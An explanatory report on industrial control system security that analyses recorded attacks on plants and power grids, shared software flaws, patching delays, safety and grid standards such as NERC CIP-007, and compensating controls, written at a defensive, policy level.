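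US nuclear power plants are the clearest example, because a regulator checks them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2009 cybersecurity rule requires operators to protect the computers that support safety, security and emergency functions. The rule doesn't prescribe a particular device, but the Commission's guidance, Regulatory Guide 5.71, describes a layered network in which data may only flow outwards from the two most protected levels. Each operator's security plan becomes a condition of its licence, so inspectors can compare the actual network with the plan. In 2013, a working group led by France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, similarly allowed only one-way links, not firewalls, between the most critical control networks, such as railway switching, and less critical ones.

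Nuclear plants have not always been isolated from outside networks. In January 2003 the Slammer worm got into the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall, and a safety display was unavailable for nearly five hours. The reactor was already shut down. Slammer used a flaw in Microsoft's database software that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier, so the plant directly shared a vulnerability with other users of that software, even though its staff believed its network was separated from outside ones.

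Byres's claim is therefore wrong about networks, at least where someone enforces and inspects the separation, but right about files and people, because even an isolated reactor control system needs maintenance and somebody has to bring in the equipment to do it. The nuclear industry is also a poor guide to most plants. The United States has fewer than 60 nuclear power sites and about 150,000 public water systems. An owner who has never had anyone look for modems probably doesn't have the air gap they claim.

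### Flaws that people and suppliers carry in

An air gap doesn't remove flaws from a computer. If a contractor plugs in an infected USB stick, the worm can exploit the same Windows flaw as it would on an office computer. Infection may even be easier, because staff have to carry updates to an isolated machine by hand and often fall behind. Kaspersky's finding that worms from around 2010 still turn up on removable media in plants is consistent with this.

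An air gap cuts intruders off from their malware once it is inside. On a connected network, an intruder can look around, steal passwords and decide what to do next. Behind a true air gap, the malware has to work without further instructions, so its developers need to know the plant's equipment in advance, as Stuxnet's did. That puts precise sabotage beyond most criminals. Cruder attacks need less preparation, since ransomware can encrypt an operator screen on its own. A one-way link also blocks incoming instructions, though it might let some stolen data out.

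Suppliers are harder to guard against because the plant has good reason to trust what they send. ISA, a professional society for automation engineers, points out that if intruders compromise an equipment maker, the maker's customers are compromised too. A guard can check a contractor's USB stick for known malware, but that check is unlikely to find malware hidden in the maker's own update. Slow updating gives some accidental protection, because a plant that installs an update a year late may hear about a problem with it before then.

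ISA also describes demonstrations in which malware turned a computer's hardware into a weak radio transmitter and sent data to a nearby phone. These have little bearing on shared vulnerabilities, because the malware must already be on the computer, somebody must place a receiver close by, and the demonstrations mainly showed how to get data out.

### Boundary devices are shared software

Most plants aren't fully isolated. They depend on firewalls, VPN gateways and remote-access servers, the same products that offices buy. Palo Alto Networks drew its data from more than 61,000 of its firewalls in OT environments. That figure covers one supplier's customers and doesn't measure market share, but it shows that plants use commercial firewalls in large numbers.

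A flaw in one of these security products is directly shared, even though the product isn't Windows or Linux and an inventory might list it only by its maker's name. Many are built on Linux or FreeBSD, so they can also inherit those systems' flaws. Jump hosts are usually ordinary Windows or Linux servers. An AI model that is good at finding flaws in office security products would therefore find flaws in the equipment that keeps outsiders away from controllers, without examining a controller.

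Rodda and Mavroudis call the boundary a "single point of failure", because owners often protect it instead of the equipment behind it. This approach is sensible for old controllers, but it makes a flaw in the firewall more useful to an intruder than a flaw in any one controller. Dragos tracks a group, SYLVANITE, that specialises in boundary devices, exploits new flaws before most owners have installed the patch, and hands its access to other intruders. Sites can also share mistakes. Umbelino notes that contractors tend to repeat the same set-up at every site, so a device left open at one plant is probably open at the contractor's other customers.

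An owner can reduce the dependence by putting two different makers' products in series, so that one flaw is not enough to let an intruder through. A one-way link goes further, because an intruder who controls the software on the office side still can't send anything in. The computers at both ends usually run Windows or Linux, but a flaw in them can't make the hardware carry data the other way.

In the hypothetical water works, every remote route to the equipment passed through one of the 40 Windows or Linux computers. If the plant had ten remote routes, and two were vendor modems connected directly to pumping-station controllers, the share of routes passing through those computers would fall to 80%. The two modems would be the easiest routes for an outsider to use. But industrial modems and routers often run Linux, and counting them as commodity devices would bring the share back to 100%.

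## What attackers used in plants and power grids

An intruder who reaches a plant's equipment often needs no software flaw to misuse it. An operator screen lets staff open breakers, so anyone who controls the screen can open them too. This is the use of a legitimate function, because the software works as its maker intended. Exploiting a flaw means making software do something its maker did not intend, such as running an attacker's code after it receives a malformed message. A patch can fix a flaw but cannot prevent the misuse of a legitimate function, and an AI model that searches code for mistakes will not report a function that works as intended.

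Controllers that accept a new program from anyone on the network fall in between. They have an OT-specific weakness, like the products in OT:ICEFALL, but the instruction they receive is an ordinary one. If missing and factory-set passwords counted as flaws, almost every attack on record would involve a flaw. It is more useful to separate them from flaws and ask, for each attack, whether a flaw in commodity software let the intruders in or helped them spread, and whether a flaw of any kind let them affect the equipment.

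### Stuxnet

The strongest evidence that shared flaws matter is Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010. It sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, and analysts estimate that it wrecked about 1,000. Natanz had no direct internet connection, so somebody probably carried the worm in on a USB stick or a contractor's computer. It then spread between Windows machines with the help of four flaws that Microsoft did not know about and one that it had already patched.

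The worm used those flaws to reach the engineering workstations. There it took over Siemens' programming software through a weakness in how that software loaded its files, and it also used a password that Siemens had built into its supervisory system. The controllers accepted the altered program as they would one from their own engineers, and changed the centrifuges' speed while operators saw normal readings.

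Symantec, a security company, later found an earlier version of Stuxnet that was circulating by 2007. It had no Windows exploits and spread only through the Siemens project files that engineers pass to each other. Its developers apparently added the Windows exploits later to reach more machines. So even in this case, the Windows flaws helped the attack spread but may not have been essential to it.

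### Three power cuts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015 intruders cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies for several hours. Staff had opened emailed Office documents and allowed the macros in them to run. Macros are small programs that Office is designed to run, so this step needed no flaw in Windows or Office. The intruders stole passwords, and months later they logged in remotely and opened breakers through the companies' own control software. They also corrupted the firmware of the converters that linked the control centre to the substations, and crews had to drive out and close breakers by hand.

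The second attack, on 17 December 2016, hit a transmission substation near Kyiv and lasted about an hour. This time malware, usually called Industroyer or CrashOverride, sent the breaker commands itself, using the protocols substations normally use. It also contained a module meant to exploit a flaw in Siemens' SIPROTEC protective relays, which Siemens had fixed in 2015. Dragos later concluded that the module failed because of a programming mistake by the attackers. If it had worked, the relays would have stopped responding, which could have left equipment unprotected when operators restored power. The attackers didn't need a software flaw to cause the blackout, but they seem to have planned to use the relay flaw to cause physical damage.

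In April 2022 Ukrainian defenders stopped a new version of this malware before it cut any power. A different attack succeeded that October, during a wave of missile strikes. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported that the intruders got into a hypervisor that hosted a substation's control software and opened the breakers with a program that comes with that software. The maker no longer supported the version in use, but Mandiant did not describe the intruders exploiting a flaw in it. Mandiant could not determine how they first entered the company's network.

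### Triton and FrostyGoop

Triton, malware that shut down a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia twice in 2017, is the clear exception. It infected the plant's safety controllers, which are separate from the other controllers and exist only to stop the process when it becomes dangerous. The malware exploited a previously unknown flaw in the firmware of Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers. Office computers don't run that firmware, so the attackers had to find the flaw by studying the product rather than Windows or Linux.

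The attackers still needed ordinary weaknesses to reach the safety controllers. They got to them from a Windows engineering workstation, and a physical switch on the controllers was in the position that allows reprogramming. The attackers could have loaded a new program without the flaw, but the flaw gave their malware deeper access, so that it could hide in the device and stay available. An error in their code probably triggered the shutdowns. What they meant to do next is unknown, but a plant can explode if an outsider secretly controls its safety controllers, so this case deserves more weight than its share of the list.

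In January 2024, more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv in western Ukraine lost heating for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos found that malware it named FrostyGoop had sent commands to heating controllers over Modbus, an old industrial protocol that has no passwords. Dragos thinks the intruders had entered about nine months earlier through an internet-facing router, using a flaw that it could not identify. Offices use the same make of router, so if Dragos is right, the intruders got in through a directly shared flaw and then turned off the heat with legitimate commands.

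### WannaCry and NotPetya in factories

The WannaCry and NotPetya worms stopped factories in 2017, although neither targeted industry. WannaCry spread in May through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months before. Renault halted production at several sites, and Honda stopped a plant near Tokyo for a day in June. In August 2018 the chipmaker TSMC lost days of production to a WannaCry variant after staff connected a new machine without scanning it.

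NotPetya began in June 2017 with a poisoned update to an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used, so the first infections needed no flaw in Windows. It then spread using the same Windows flaw as WannaCry and passwords it collected from infected computers, so a fully patched machine could be infected through an unpatched one on the same network. The drug company Merck lost so much production that it borrowed vaccine doses from a US government stockpile. The White House put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

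A flaw in a commodity operating system clearly mattered in both worm attacks, and patching would have prevented much of WannaCry. Plants stopped because they could not run without their Windows computers. Neither worm tried to affect a controller.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers, a smaller plant and a manufacturing company. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national incident response team, describes the equipment device by device, which few public accounts do.

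Every farm had an internet-facing device that served as both firewall and VPN gateway and let users log in with only a password. Some of these devices had gone for long periods with known flaws, including ones that would let an outsider run code. The intruders reset every device before leaving, which erased the logs, so CERT Polska could not establish whether they got in through a flaw or with a password. It notes that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts across sites, in which case one stolen password could have given access to many farms.

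At the farms, the intruders logged in to remote terminal units with a factory-set account and loaded corrupted firmware. They used factory-set passwords to delete files on protective relays and on controllers that run Linux, and to wipe Windows operator screens. At some farms the operator screens had a different password, and the intruders failed to break in and did not damage those machines.

The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity. According to CERT Polska, the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped.

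Several of the devices had flaws that an intruder able to log in as the administrator did not need. Hitachi Energy, which made the terminal units, had added a feature that checks the signature on new firmware. No farm whose units supported the feature had switched it on, and a flaw in it would have let an intruder get past the check anyway. The damaged relays ran version 1.1 of the Relion 650 firmware, which seems to be one of the versions for which Hitachi Energy offers only workarounds for the BadAlloc flaws. The Linux controllers very likely had unpatched Linux flaws too.

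The larger heat and power plant kept running. Intruders had been in its network on and off since March and had stolen administrators' passwords and studied its control systems, but security software stopped their wiping program on more than 100 computers. The manufacturing company's boundary device had once been vulnerable, and criminals had posted its stolen configuration on a forum, so the password used at this site was probably stolen through an old flaw in commodity security software. Incident counts that classify break-ins as either stolen passwords or software flaws would probably not show this connection.

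The smaller plant supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reports that the intruders crossed into it from a wind farm through a private mobile network that the grid operator ran for its own equipment. They then put the plant's Siemens controllers into stop mode and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down, but the operators' quick work kept customers from losing heat or electricity. The controller the intruders entered through still had its factory-set password. It was not visible on the internet, so an exposure scan would not have found it.

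Investigators disagree about who carried out the attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blames Static Tundra, a group that analysts link to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos blame a different group with moderate confidence. Dragos calls that group ELECTRUM and also holds it partly responsible for Ukraine's 2015 and 2016 power cuts. CERT Polska based its attribution on the servers and routers that the intruders used. It found the malware only loosely similar to the other group's and could not rule that group in or out.

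### Controllers on the internet, 2023 to 2026

Attackers linked to Iran have had even less need for software flaws because they have mostly used exposed controllers. In a campaign that began in November 2023, a group called CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 US controllers made by Unitronics and replaced their programs. Many of the controllers had a default password or none.

The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with six other agencies, describes a wider campaign, active since at least March 2026, against Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens controllers. The intruders connected to badly configured controllers with the makers' own engineering software. They copied the control programs, altered or deleted parts, and changed the readings that operators saw. Some changes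 disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so a process could become unsafe without warning. At one site the altered program still did its normal work but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits.

On 26 and 27 July, a coordinated attack disrupted water and wastewater systems in more than 30 Minnesota communities. In Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, the treatment plant's pump stopped, and residents drew on a storage tank. Workers took manual control and restored the flow within a couple of hours (OPB, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, 2026). US intelligence agencies think Iran was probably responsible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). When The Hacker News (2026) reported on the attack, Minnesota officials had not identified the type of controller, the attackers' means of entry or any vulnerability.

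In a separate notice, the FBI (2026) says that water utilities in at least seven states have reported incidents since 27 July. The intruders changed the network addresses and passwords of Rockwell's MicroLogix controllers, settings that owners are meant to be able to change, and the utilities lost monitoring and control.

Another important exception is an OT-specific flaw in Rockwell's Logix controllers and engineering software. SecurityWeek's *Rockwell Vulnerability Allowing Remote ICS Hacking Exploited in Attacks* reports that Rockwell and CISA have confirmed attacks on it. Researchers disclosed the flaw in 2021, and it weakens the check a controller uses to recognise genuine engineering software. In *Coordinated "cyberattack" on Minnesota water utilities*, a post for Tenable, snarang (2026) links the flaw's place in the KEV catalogue to the Iranian campaign, but notes that the joint advisory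 does not name the flaw and that nobody has confirmed its use in Minnesota. Rockwell's list of affected products does not include the MicroLogix models in the FBI's notice, so the flaw cannot explain those incidents, though it may explain others.

Intruders who understand the machinery can do expensive damage just by changing its settings. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a food plant in Israel where an intruder switched refrigeration valves to manual control and held them open, which flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroyed them. The company that handled the response blames a group directed by the Iranian state. By contrast, malware called ZionSiphon, aimed at Israeli water plants, deleted itself because of a mistake in its code. Kaspersky's researchers, whose quarterly review covers both incidents,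 think most attempts fail because the attackers know too little about the process. That limit does not depend on how many flaws the equipment contains.

### Ransomware

Criminals who want money reach far more companies than saboteurs do. Dragos tracked 119 ransomware groups that affected 3,300 industrial organisations in 2025, up from 80 groups in 2024. Manufacturers made up more than two-thirds of the victims. The total includes organisations whether or not their plants were affected, so some may have lost only their email or accounts. But Dragos thinks the real number is much higher, because companies record many plant incidents as IT ones. Every OT ransomware case that Dragos worked on in 2025 involved significant disruption to operations, but a company is unlikely to call in an OT specialist unless its operations are in trouble.

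Ransomware can stop production without sending any commands to a controller. Suppose it encrypts the control server and operator screens in the invented waterworks. The controllers keep dosing chemicals to the last set points they received, so nothing physical changes at first. The operators can no longer see tank levels or alarms, and they have to walk to each cabinet to adjust anything. A waterworks can run this way for some time, but a chemical plant may be unsafe to run without screens and alarms, so its operators shut it down.

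Factories also need information from computers to run. A packaging line needs order details and label text, and a drug maker must record each batch before selling it. If the servers that hold this information stop, the line stops even though its motors still work. Losing the engineering workstation slows recovery, because engineers need it to check or reload the control programs.

Virtualisation increases the effect, because criminals who encrypt one physical server disable every control-room computer that runs on it, whatever security software each Windows copy has. The criminals may not need to reach the plant. In May 2021 ransomware hit the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the US East Coast, and as a precaution the company shut the pipeline for five days. The intruders had logged in to an old VPN account with a stolen password.

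Exploiting a software flaw is only one way for ransomware to get in, but once inside it almost always encrypts machines that run a commodity operating system. The number of Windows and virtualisation servers in a plant is therefore a rough guide to how closely its exposure to ransomware resembles an office's.

### Cases that nobody recorded, and flaws that nobody needed

Few attacks are on the public record, and some are there by luck. Staff at the smaller Polish plant first blamed a contractor's mistake and reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. After Triton's first shutdown, in June 2017, the manufacturer examined a controller but did not discover the intrusion, and the attackers were still there when the plant stopped again in August. Dragos reports that 30% of its incident response cases began with a fault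 that the plant could not explain. If a plant fixes such a fault without investigating it, any attack that caused it is not counted.

Some attacks are reported with few technical details. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a British power plant was offline for four days in July. The government confirmed only an incident at a small generator, which it did not name, and nobody has published the attack method. The national cybersecurity centre is understood to have received no outage reports from regulated power stations (Irish Times, 2026). An outage at a generator too small for the reporting rules might never become public.

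Missing records can hide how attackers got in or how far they went. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) describes a US utility where, in May 2025, intruders exploited flaws in Ivanti's software for managing staff phones. They took login details and used them to move further into the network. The break-in through commodity software is certain, but responders could not tell whether the intruders had gone on towards the plant, because nobody had recorded the traffic in the neighbouring networks. In Poland, the damage was well documented, but the evidence of how the attackers got in was lost.

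The cases are not independent either. The US and UK governments attribute the Ukrainian power cuts of 2015 and 2016 and NotPetya to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, and Mandiant attributes the October 2022 power cut to the same unit. If Dragos is right about Poland, the same people probably carried out that attack. A preference for operators' own tools could be one experienced team's habit as easily as a general rule.

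We also can't tell from the record what attackers would do if the easy ways in disappeared. The Polish intruders did not use the flaw in the firmware check because the check was off. If plants switched such checks on and changed their passwords, some attackers would give up, as they did with the Polish operator screens that had a different password. Others would probably start looking for flaws, and Triton shows that a well-funded team can find them in controllers. Attackers now also have help from AI. In August NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warned of intruders who combine known flaws and weak passwords with AI-written scripts, and at a Mexican water utility an intruder relying on AI models tried and failed to reach the control system.

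### The cases side by side

Makrakis, Kolias and colleagues (2021) found in their survey *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* that widely available tools help attackers both early and late in an intrusion, and that weaknesses in OT protocols can let attackers affect physical processes. The cases mostly fit these findings, but the evidence is stronger for the second half of an attack than for the first.

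Of the 11 attacks in the table, three definitely used a flaw in commodity software to enter or spread, and two apparently did not. In the other six, how the attackers got in is unknown or only suspected. The common claim that attackers log in with stolen passwords is plausible, and Dragos's own cases support it, but these famous attacks can't establish it.

Nine of the 11 attacks were aimed at equipment. In six of those, the intruders caused the known effects with legitimate functions or unchanged passwords. Stuxnet, Triton and at least some attacks on Rockwell controllers used OT-specific flaws. None of the nine is known to have used an inherited flaw in a controller, although families of such flaws, including URGENT/11 and Ripple20, put hundreds of products at risk. In the recorded attacks, intruders have used shared flaws to get into plants and to stop the computers around the equipment,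 but so far not to take over the equipment itself.

| Attack | Flaw in commodity software, to enter or spread? | Flaw of any kind, to affect the equipment? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, found 2010 | Yes, several in Windows; none in the earliest known version | Yes, in Siemens' engineering software; the controllers accepted the new program | About 1,000 centrifuges wrecked |
| Ukraine, 2015 | No; emailed documents and stolen passwords | No | About 225,000 customers without power for hours |
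| Ukraine, 2016 | Unknown | No for the power cut; an attempt on a relay flaw failed | Part of Kyiv without power for about an hour |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Yes, in Windows | Not attempted | Car plants stopped |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Not at first; yes to spread, along with stolen passwords | Not attempted | Drug production and other manufacturing stopped |
| Triton, 2017 | Unknown | Yes, in the safety controller's firmware | Petrochemical plant shut down twice |
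| Ukraine, October 2022 | Unknown | No | Power cut during missile strikes |
| FrostyGoop, 2024 | Suspected, in a router | No | More than 600 buildings without heating for almost two days |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Unknown; the boundary devices had had known flaws | No; factory-set passwords | Remote control lost, generation unaffected |
| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | Unknown; entry through a wind farm | No | Turbine stopped briefly, customers unaffected |
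| US controllers, 2026 | Apparently not; the controllers were on the internet | Mostly no; attackers have also used a Rockwell flaw, but its role here is unclear | Altered programs, false readings, some disruption |

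## How long fixes take in plants and grid utilities

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the licensed network stack used by the dosing controller at the hypothetical water works, and the stack's supplier publishes a corrected version the same week. As with the stacks in Project Memoria, the water works can't install the fix until the controller's maker has tested and released new firmware. The water works then has to notice the release, test the firmware on a spare controller (a step engineers call qualification), and wait for a day when it can stop dosing.

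### Measured delays

Studies have timed only parts of this sequence, and the best figures are old. Trend Micro and its Zero Day Initiative studied hundreds of flaws in operator-screen software from 2015 and 2016 and found that makers took 150 days on average to fix them, SecurityWeek reports. For an inherited flaw, the maker also has to get the fix from its supplier.

*You Can't Patch a Running Plant* (Solsona Zea, Moreno González and Stockinger, 2026) reports that maintenance windows may be months apart or come only with the annual shutdown. All three authors work for infraone, which sells industrial security services, and they draw on their experience of clients' plants rather than a survey.

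In *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2017) followed more than 100,000 control devices that were visible on the internet. Fewer than 30% moved to a patched version within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure. These devices may be patched faster or slower than those not exposed to the internet, because owners who leave a controller online may be careless about updates but also have the most urgent reason to install them.

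| Step | Duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Maker fixes its own operator-screen software | 150 days on average | Flaws from 2015 and 2016, reported by SecurityWeek |
| Maker releases a fix for an inherited flaw | 308 days after disclosure | Schneider Electric, the slowest maker in Forescout's records |
| Plant waits for a shutdown | Months, or up to a year | Experience of Solsona Zea and colleagues |
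| Exposed controllers reach a patched version | Fewer than 30% within 60 days | Scans by Wang and colleagues |
| OT devices with the URGENT/11 flaws get the fix | 3% after 17 months | Armis |

Nobody seems to have measured qualification time separately. If qualification takes 30 days, the maker takes 150, and the plant shuts down once a year, the average wait for the shutdown is about 182 days and the whole sequence averages about 362.

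AI could shorten the maker's part of the wait. POWER Magazine argued in April that AI-written patches could greatly shorten timelines in the power sector, where patches have historically needed months of coordination with vendors. If the maker in this example finished in one day instead of 150, the average total would fall to 213 days. A given plant would get the fix either a full year sooner or no sooner, because a fix goes in at the September shutdown whether it is ready in March or June.

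Plants also have reasons to distrust a new fix. Tofino Security's *Patching for SCADA and ICS Security*, a blog post from a company that sold industrial firewalls, cites a study of operating systems in which 14.8% to 24.4% of fixes were incorrect. Of those, 43% caused crashes, hangs, corrupted data or new security problems, so roughly 6% to 10% of all fixes did serious harm to some users, though not necessarily on every machine. The post also says that 60% of the control-system patches ICS-CERT examined in 2011 failed to fix the reported flaw. *Window of exposure… a real problem for SCADA systems?* (2013), a paper from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the same 60%, but both took it from the same ICS-CERT official, so it is a single report, now 15 years old.

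Late patching also happens outside industry. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022) traces 132 delayed patching tasks at two healthcare organisations over about four years to technical, personal and organisational causes. Plants have the same causes of delay, and they also run processes that they can't stop at will.

### A Windows screen and a controller

An operator screen that runs Windows takes less time to fix. Microsoft publishes fixes every month, and the control software vendor tests them against its product and tells customers which ones are safe to install. Many plants wait for that approval, partly because they could lose the vendor's support if they don't. Where two servers do the same job, engineers can update and restart one while the other runs the plant, so they may not need to shut the plant down.

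Vendor approval is the weak point in patching, because a vendor that has gone out of business or no longer tests the version a plant uses will never approve a patch. The plant's control systems then remain exposed to the same CVE that was fixed on its office computers months ago, even though any technician could download the Microsoft patch.

A controller normally has to stop while an engineer loads new firmware, and the engineer may then have to reload the control program and check the inputs and outputs one by one. For remote pumping stations, someone has to drive to the site with a laptop.

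Researchers have tried to patch controllers without stopping them. *ICSPatch* (2022) describes a prototype that finds certain flaws in a controller's program and changes the program in memory while it runs. Finding the flaw took under a minute in most of the test programs and about five minutes in one for a chemical plant. Inserting the patch took around a third of a second or less. The researchers tested the prototype on a real controller connected to a simulated desalination plant. The prototype repairs the program that a plant's engineers wrote, so it would not help with a flawed network stack in the firmware. An owner would still want to test the patch before using it on live equipment, which takes much longer than inserting it.

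### What the safety and security standards require

Safety controllers, such as the ones Triton infected, take even longer to fix. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4 by how rarely they may fail. A level 3 function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, must fail less than once in 1,000 demands.

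A maker that changes the software must start with an impact analysis of which parts the change could affect and whether it could create a hazard. The maker then returns to the earliest affected stage of development and repeats the work from there, including tests of the changed modules and any that depend on them. At the higher levels, the standard strongly recommends validating the complete system again. An outside body usually certifies the product for particular firmware versions, so the maker normally has to submit the new version too. After installation, the plant has its own duties, including testing that the shutdown still works.

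Even a one-line security fix can require weeks of certification work, because the process doesn't depend on the size of the change. If makers put the network code on a separate module and show that it can't disturb the safety logic, they can patch that code without reopening the whole certificate. The safety standard tells designers to consider malicious action where it is reasonably foreseeable, so leaving a flaw unpatched is also a safety decision.

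The IEC 62443 security standards divide responsibility for patching between owners and equipment makers and set no universal deadline. Part 2-3, a technical report from 2015, advises owners to keep an inventory, track new patches, test them and schedule their installation. It also defines a common file format in which makers can state which patches work with their products. Part 4-1, which covers the makers' development process, requires them to test their security updates, tell customers whether a product works with updates to its operating system or other outside components, and offer a mitigation when they don't approve an update. A maker that follows Part 4-1 gives customers more information between Microsoft's release of a patch and the maker's approval, but the plant still decides when to act.

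### The grid's 35-day rule

North American grid operators do have a deadline. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes their mandatory standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. Requirement R2 of standard CIP-007-6 covers patching, and *CIP-007-6 R2 Security Patch Management* (Rosemond, 2026) sets out its steps for Texas RE, a regional body that enforces it.

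A utility must list the sources it watches for security patches. At least once every 35 calendar days, it must check those sources for new patches and decide which apply. Within 35 days of finishing that evaluation, it must either install each applicable patch or cover it in a new or revised mitigation plan. The plan must be dated and say how the utility will deal with the flaw and by when.

A utility can therefore wait about 70 days before acting on a patch released the day after an evaluation, and it may then write a plan instead of installing the patch. The utility chooses the plan's end date, and a designated senior manager or a delegate can extend it, so the rule sets no fixed limit on the time to patch. If a utility lists its control-system vendor instead of Microsoft as its patch source, the first 35 days would seem to start only when the vendor releases its approved version.

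The rule leaves out a great deal of equipment:

- Devices that nobody can update, and products with no source of patches. R2 covers only equipment that is "updateable and for which a patching source exists", so a product can leave the rule's scope when its maker abandons it.
- Low-impact systems. NERC sorts the computers that run the high-voltage grid by the harm their loss could cause, and R2 applies to the high- and medium-impact groups, such as large control centres and major substations. According to FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), most systems are in the low-impact group, which has fewer requirements.
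- Most local distribution networks, the kind of network that intruders attacked in Ukraine in 2015, because they are not part of the high-voltage grid.
- Reactor systems that come under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own cybersecurity rule.
- In practice, some plants that have not registered. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that FERC staff found new generators running before their owners had registered them.

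Critics say the rule leads utilities to spend effort badly on the systems it covers. A post on Energy Central, a site for utility staff, objects that it ignores how much risk each patch addresses. A utility can't skip a patch because it addresses little or no risk and spend the time on a more dangerous flaw. It can write a mitigation plan instead, but each plan adds paperwork and a deadline of its own. The objection is reasonable because attackers exploit so few flaws, but a rule that let utilities judge the risk themselves would be harder to audit.

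### How well utilities comply

Utilities often report themselves for breaking this rule. WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026), from the body that enforces the standards in western North America, says that self-reports under the cybersecurity standards rose 50% in four years, with a notable upward trend for patch management. Across all regions, five cybersecurity standards accounted for more than 800 cases of noncompliance in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). The most-reported engineering standard had 89. AssurX (2026), which sells compliance software to utilities, says that CIP-007 is the most violated NERC standard year after year.

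These figures count rule violations, and a utility that finishes an evaluation on day 36 is in violation even if it installs every patch the next morning. CIP-007 also covers more than patching. WECC lists stronger internal controls among the reasons that self-reports can rise, because a utility with better checks catches more of its own mistakes. After its audits in the 2025 financial year, FERC (2025) concluded that most of the utilities' security processes met the mandatory requirements, though some potential noncompliance remained. Neither the audits nor the self-reports show how many days utilities typically take to install a patch.

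Conditions are probably worse outside the rule's scope. WECC reviewed utilities' self-certifications for 2025 and found that many utilities had weak oversight of the outside companies that can access their low-impact systems.

### What changed in 2026

FERC approved two changes in March, and neither shortens the 35-day periods. The new version of CIP-003 requires utilities to authenticate remote users of low-impact systems, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious communications. It doesn't require them to patch those systems. Two individual commenters, Haddad and Ravnitzky, objected that the proposal required detection without adequate requirements to respond. FERC answered that NERC could reasonably begin with access and detection, and that utilities must already have incident response plans.

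The other change updates the standards for virtualised control rooms and includes a new version of the patching standard, CIP-007-7. It takes effect in July 2028, according to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2*. NERC's *Errata and Supplemental Petition* dates the original filing to July 2024, so the change was not a response to this year's AI models. NERC has told FERC that it will weigh the standards against emerging risks, including AI, in its planning document, the CIP Roadmap.

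The clearest rule change in response to AI came from CISA and binds only federal agencies. Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June, sets deadlines by whether a machine is exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate its use, and how much control it gives them. Tenable counts 16 tiers, and the most dangerous flaws must be fixed within three days. CISA said one reason for the directive was that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the flaw's exploitation. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* quotes CISA's acting director strongly encouraging private operators of critical infrastructure to do something similar. The three-day deadline is not directly comparable to a utility's 70 days because it applies only to the worst flaws, but no grid rule sets a similarly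 short deadline for those flaws.

### Flaws that never get a fix

Some flaws are never fixed. Dragos found no patch or mitigation in about a quarter of the advisories it reviewed for 2025, and Securin found no fix for 42% of the flaws in US water equipment, though some of these flaws are recent and may be patched later. The share without a fix was probably higher in the past. ENISA cites a 2012 conference talk that found patches for fewer than half of 364 public control-system flaws. However, the talk counted all flaws without a patch, while Dragos counts only advisories with neither a patch nor a mitigation, so comparing the two figures overstates the improvement.

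Vendors rarely fix newly found vulnerabilities in products past their support date, and most of the design flaws in OT:ICEFALL require a new controller rather than a patch.

The best-known example is a flaw in how Rockwell's Logix controllers check that engineering software is genuine. When Rockwell and CISA disclosed it in 2021, they said that a patch could not mitigate it. The check depends on a secret built into the products, and changing the code can't make a leaked secret secret again. Rockwell instead told owners to keep the controller's physical switch in the run position, restrict network access, and turn on an authenticated version of its protocol where the hardware supports it. Attackers were using the flaw five years later. A three-day patching deadline would not have helped these owners unless it made them follow that advice.

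### Compensating controls

Rockwell recommends compensating controls, which protect a flawed device without repairing it. An owner might put a firewall in front of an old controller, switch off its unused web server, allow only approved programs to run on a Windows XP screen, or install a filter that blocks attempts to use a known flaw. Owners can make most of these changes without a shutdown. A firewall rule can also protect against flaws nobody has found yet, which a patch can't do.

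For anything an owner can't protect, Solsona Zea and colleagues recommend separate plant accounts that don't rely on the office's login system, and tested backups of controller programs. These measures deal with stolen passwords and recovery, so they would have helped in attacks where patching was irrelevant.

The evidence that such controls work comes mainly from incidents, because researchers can't randomly assign firewalls to plants. In the Polish attacks, a different password protected the operator screens at some farms, and security software protected computers at the large heat and power plant. The same intruders attacked the sites that lost equipment, which makes this better evidence than most, though it covers only a handful of sites.

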